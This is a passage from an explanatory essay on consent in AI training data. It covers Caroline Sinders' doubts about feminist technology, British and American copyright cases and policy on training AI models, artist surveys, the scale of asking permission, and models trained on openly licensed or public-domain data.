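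A rule about replacement would require permission for an imitation of Mengert but not for collage or research. It would be difficult to apply to a general image generator, because one person uses it for parody and another to avoid hiring an illustrator. It would also cover much less than Sinders asks for. For example, the children whose photographs Human Rights Watch found in LAION-5B had a reason to object even though they had no livelihood at stake.

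### Doubts about feminist technology

The Good Robot released its interview with Sinders on 29 May 2024, but it was probably recorded earlier, since Sinders refers to 2023 as the present. In the interview, Sinders doubted that feminist technology is possible under capitalism and venture capital, with so much technology coming from Silicon Valley. They said they aim for something better than the status quo, knowing that the ideal may not arrive in their lifetime. They admitted that Feminist Data Set had become less hopeful since they started it.

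Sinders said that policy work had changed their approach to building software. In their view, "it's not just the data set" that matters, but also the product, the way people build it and the process for redress, meaning a way for people to report harm and get a response.

The change was gradual. In the Reimagining the Internet interview, from about 2021, Sinders had already wondered whether software could ever be feminist. They also pointed out that a system with fair outputs might still depend on unfair working conditions.

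Sinders did not fully argue for the claim about capitalism, but one can reconstruct an argument from their other work. Investors who expect fast growth have little reason to pay for slow data collection, permission and staff who answer complaints. These practices make feminist technology expensive for any one company but not impossible, because a law could impose the same costs on every competitor. Sinders' remarks on their former employer, the Wikimedia Foundation, suggest that removing investors would not be enough. Wikimedia is a nonprofit, but Sinders said its reliance on volunteer labour was not a feminist value.

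These doubts weaken any claim that a small data set is a remedy in itself. Kalu's data set had only 32 pictures, and a collection of faces gathered with consent could still be used in a deepfake tool. Small size does make redress easier. If a data set holds a few thousand texts and its curators know who wrote each one, they can find a disputed item, remove it and retrain a small model at little cost. Whether anyone has the authority and money to do that depends on ownership rather than on the data.

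Sinders made a similar suggestion for social networks, saying that perhaps a network of 100 people could put feminist principles of safety into practice and become a blueprint for larger ones. They did not explain how the blueprint would work for millions of users, when moderators can no longer know the people they protect. A workshop that wanted its data set to be a model for commercial AI would face the same difficulty.

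## Copyright law and data sets built on permission, 2025 and 2026

In December 2024 the British government proposed to let AI developers train on copyrighted work unless its owner objected. In the interview with Siegel Family Endowment, from about that time, Sinders announced a town hall with the Design and Artists Copyright Society (DACS), which collects royalties for visual artists. This was separate from the town hall that DACS held in December 2021 for an earlier consultation. Sinders also announced a report, due in March, that would respond to a government inquiry on generative AI and draw on workshops in which artists discussed their fears about copyright and the opportunities they saw. Sinders did not name the inquiry. If they meant the consultation on the December proposal, a March report would have missed the deadline of 25 February 2025.

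On 27 May 2025 Sinders joined a panel on graphic design and the visual arts at the Design Museum in London, with 160 people in the audience. The Design Museum's *We Need to Talk About AI* lists lost jobs and weak copyright protection among the concerns behind the event. LSE's *Dr Luke McDonagh presents his research on Copyright and AI* (2025) covers the research of another panellist, the law scholar Luke McDonagh, but not Sinders' remarks. McDonagh had helped other academics write a 45-page submission to the UK legislative process, in which Sinders was not involved. Sinders took part in the British debate, but there is no evidence that they influenced its outcome.

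### What artists told DACS

DACS had surveyed artists about AI at the end of 2023. Of its 1,000 respondents, 95 percent thought developers should ask before training on their work, 93 percent wanted credit and 94 percent wanted payment, according to Copyright Agency's *UK artists want better regulation of AI* (2024).

According to DJS Research's *Almost nine in ten artists want the UK government to bring in safeguards...* (2024), DACS sent the online questionnaire through its mailing list and social media, and 94.2 percent of respondents were artists. The rest were artists' representatives or beneficiaries. The Independent's *Visual artists need better protection from AI, group warns* reports that the poll went to 180,000 members worldwide, so fewer than one in a hundred answered. Artists who were already worried about AI were presumably more likely to reply, and DACS has an interest in licensing.

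Other surveys had similar results, though. In a survey of more than 13,500 writers by the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, 91 percent wanted developers to ask permission. Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) identifies a "pragmatic middle" of creative workers. Although most of this group use AI at least weekly, 92 percent opposed training on artists' work without consent.

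DACS also found that 84 percent would join a licensing scheme that paid them when developers used their work. Writing as the society's head of policy, Selhi (2024) recommends blanket licences and levies in *AI and Artists*. Under a blanket licence, a company pays one fee to use everything in a society's catalogue. Under a levy, companies pay into a fund for creators, who may have no right to refuse. A levy could therefore provide the payment that 94 percent wanted even if developers never asked permission, as 95 percent wanted them to.

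### Whether training needs permission

The British consultation offered four options: leave the law alone, require licences in every case, permit data mining broadly, or permit it with an opt-out and transparency rules. Ministers preferred the last option. Of those who answered through the government's online survey tool, 88 percent supported requiring licences in every case and 3 percent supported the government's choice, according to Ocula's *UK Artists Demand Tighter Protections from AI*. Many respondents used template answers from campaigning organisations, so the result is better evidence of organised opposition than of public opinion.

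Ministers gave up their preference for the opt-out in the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 18 March. They said they would not reform copyright until they were confident of the effects, and would not intervene in the licensing market for now. Earlier that month, a House of Lords committee had blamed unlicensed use and poor transparency rather than outdated law, according to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026). The Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *AI and copyright* (2026) is an October letter in which its chair, Caroline Dinenage, asked which minister was now in charge of the subject.

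British law therefore remains as it was before the consultation. Its exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies protected works in Britain to train a commercial product normally needs a licence. But a company can train its model in another country. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion but dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. Getty also argued that the model was itself an infringing copy. The High Court rejected this remaining copyright argument in November 2025 because the model does not store the pictures. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal a year later. Even if Getty won, the ruling would not resolve the training claim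 it dropped.

American courts decide whether unlicensed copying is "fair use" by weighing four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for AI companies within days of each other, for different reasons. In Bartz v. Anthropic, William Alsup held that training a chatbot on books was lawful but that building a library of pirated copies was not. In Kadrey v. Meta, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases, since a model can flood the market with competing books.

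The first American appeal court to consider the question ruled against the developer. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the finding of infringement, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports. The judges called it an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Ross's tool competed with Westlaw and did not generate text, so chatbot developers can argue that the ruling doesn't apply to them.

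### Lawful copying without the author

Anthropic had also bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Alsup found this lawful too. An author whose book the company bought second-hand received nothing and had no chance to refuse. This use still fails Sinders' test of consent, credit and compensation.

In July 2026 a judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement in the same case, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, as AP (2026) reported. The settlement compensates owners for the pirated copies but does not give them a right to refuse training on copies that a company obtains lawfully.

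A licence can also exclude the author from the decision, because copyright often belongs to somebody else. In 2024 the owner of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis sold Microsoft access to its material for an initial fee of $10 million, and scholars complained that nobody had told them. Adobe trained its Firefly image generator partly on pictures that photographers had uploaded to its stock library. Their agreement with Adobe allowed this, and Adobe later paid them a bonus, but many had signed up before image generators existed.

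Selhi wants artists to be able to find out whether a third party has wrongly authorised a use on their behalf. That would help someone whose agent exceeded their powers, but not a scholar who signed a valid contract in 2005, when neither side was thinking about language models. At present most artists could not discover that their work had been used. More than 10,000 people have signed Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which asks for a legal duty to disclose the copyrighted works in training data. In August 2026 the government replied only that it would look at best practice.

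### How long asking would take

Developers often object that nobody could ask permission for data on the scale of LAION-5B, the index of scraped images behind Stable Diffusion. The time needed is easy to estimate. If a data set has N items, each request takes m minutes and one request covers k items, then

years of continuous work = (N × m) ÷ (k × 525,600)

where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. For 5.85 billion items, at one minute each and one item per request, the answer is about 11,000 years. A staff of 10,000 working 2,000 hours a year would need almost five years.

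But many pictures share an owner. If each request covered, say, 500 pictures, the total would fall to 22 years of continuous work, which 100 people working normal hours could do in about a year. If each of the 180,000 members of DACS, a collecting society, offered 100 works, a single negotiation would cover 18 million pictures.

Software can send a million emails in a day, so most of the work is finding the right person and handling the replies. The Anthropic settlement gives some idea of how well this can work. Authors or publishers claimed about 91 percent of the books, leaving roughly 43,000 unclaimed despite the offer of $3,000 each. The owners of these books were relatively easy to find, because publishers keep contracts and the settlement covered only books with a registered copyright. A family photograph on an old blog has no contract or registration, and the person who posted it may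 not be the person in it.

Bulk permission also saves time partly by changing who gives it. When a stock library agrees for all its photographers, k may be a million, but the photographers themselves haven't been asked. A collecting society can give its members more choice by asking each of them once, explaining the use and leaving out those who refuse.

### Models trained on permitted data

A developer can also avoid most requests for permission by using works whose owners have already allowed reuse or whose copyright has expired. The largest careful test of this for language models is *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025). The team collected 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, old books and government documents. It accepted only works that were in the public domain or had licences allowing anyone to reuse them for any purpose,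 so it excluded works whose licences forbid commercial use.

The team then trained two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). One was trained on 1 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, and the other on 2 trillion. They performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on similar amounts of text not limited to permitted sources. Comma did relatively well on academic knowledge and coding, and worse on everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues also tested Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens and performed far better. The results show that permitted text can produce a small model that is competent by the standards of 2023, when Llama 2 was released, but they don't establish that there is enough such text to train a leading model.

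Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2023) trained image generators called CommonCanvas on about 70 million photographs with Creative Commons licences, roughly 3 percent of the number in LAION's English collection. Human judges rated the largest model about equal to Stable Diffusion 2. Most of the photographs lacked usable captions, so the team generated them with BLIP-2. That model was trained partly on LAION images, so the captions still depended in part on scraped data.

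Spawning, a company that the musicians Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst founded with two colleagues, used a similar method for *Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024). The data set holds 12.4 million pictures that are out of copyright or whose owners have given up their rights, with machine-written captions. Spawning stores the pictures itself, so they remain available when the original links stop working, and users can flag a doubtful item for removal. The data set has better provenance records and means of redress than LAION.

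None of these teams asked authors one by one. A photographer who chose an open licence in 2010 did agree to reuse by strangers, which is much more than the silence that LAION's team relied on. But nobody choosing a licence then could have had image generators in mind. Using a work whose copyright has expired involves no agreement from its author. Kandpal and colleagues left out several sources because of "license laundering", in which someone republishes another person's work under a licence they had no right to grant.

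For *The Call*, an exhibition at the Serpentine gallery in London in 2024 and 2025, Herndon and Dryhurst recorded 15 community choirs around Britain with the singers' permission. The choirs sang from a songbook that the artists had written specifically to produce training data, and the artists used the recordings to train models that generate choral singing. The artists and the gallery also set up a data trust, an arrangement through which the choirs could share decisions about later uses of the recordings. Sinders' idea of a data set as a community's self-portrait fits this project better than the others. The models can sing, which is a much narrower ability than answering questions or drawing whatever a user describes.

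Apertus is a Swiss language model released in 2025, with versions of up to 70 billion parameters trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its developers removed pages from sites that blocked AI crawlers, even if the pages had been copied before the block. This is opt-out, so it doesn't meet Sinders' standard, but it shows that a developer can honour refusals made after pages are copied but before training. Removing these pages may have little effect on a model's general knowledge. Fan and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models with and without the blocked sites, and found almost no loss on general questions but weaker results in biomedicine when major publishers were missing.

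In these projects, people were asked less directly for permission as the data sets grew. The choirs could meet the people who wanted to use their voices, while for writers whose work is in the Common Pile, the only sign of permission was a licence notice.

### Cost, burden and the limits of copyright

Licensing may favour rich companies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, which would bankrupt almost any university laboratory or small firm. The Lords committee wanted the government to support a licensing market that works for developers and owners "of different sizes", according to the Museums Association's *Cultural industries must be protected from 'danger' of generative AI, says report* (2026). A collecting society could help by charging according to revenue, so that a nonprofit paid little. Free copying also favours companies that can afford the most computing power. The objection that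 licensing favours the rich is strong against private deals between large publishers and large developers, but much weaker against a public tariff that anyone can use.

Individual consent could also become a burden for the people it is meant to protect. If 200 developers each wrote to an illustrator, she would have to spend her time reading contracts or agree without reading them. Opting out is probably a heavier burden. In *BRAID Researchers' Response to the UK AI & Copyright Consultation* (Bryan-Kinns, Bunz, Collett and colleagues, 2025), Clementine Collett points out that an artist must opt out for every copy of every work, past and future. Nick Bryan-Kinns adds that opting out fails when someone else has posted a copy without the rights reservation, a problem that opt-in would remove. Both belong to a research programme in which Sinders was also a fellow, but Sinders did not sign the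 response.

Caterina Moruzzi, another of the researchers, wants artists to have more specific choices, such as allowing search engines but refusing training, and admits that more choices mean more mental effort. A collecting society or union could store an artist's answers and apply them to every request, but the artist would still have to trust that organisation and update the answers as the technology changed.

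Opt-in may also distort the data, since people who agree can differ from those who refuse. Kate Miltner, by contrast, expects that paying creators from marginalised groups to contribute work about themselves could make data sets more diverse. This is plausible, but the imbalance in Feminist Data Set shows that inviting contributions is not enough to ensure diversity.

The deepest objection is that copyright protects the wrong thing. It gives owners control over a particular expression, so it does little for an artist whose style a model imitates. In DACS's survey, 69 percent of respondents shared that worry. Copyright doesn't usually help the person in a photograph either. A large company that owns summaries of public court decisions won the Ross case. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises how the court handled merger, the rule that copyright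 does not cover words when there are only a few ways to express an idea. If that criticism is right, stronger copyright can restrict public knowledge without giving any individual author a say.

Klein and D'Ignazio's proposed principle of consent would join others that include examining power, challenging it and making labour visible. Read alongside them, consent concerns the people who make the data or appear in it, whoever owns the copyright. A publisher's licence could therefore satisfy a court without meeting this principle. Sinders would probably agree, since their questions about deepfakes also begin with the people shown. Researchers can ignore the principle, though, because unlike copyright it can't be enforced in court.

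Supporters of copyright can reply that it is the only one of these tools to have produced a billion-dollar payment so far, and that other laws can cover what it misses. Data protection law already gives people in Britain and the EU some control over pictures of themselves. In March 2026 the British government said it would consider a new right over digital replicas, meaning AI copies of a person's face or voice. It had planned a consultation for that summer, but in October Dinenage was still asking when it would begin.
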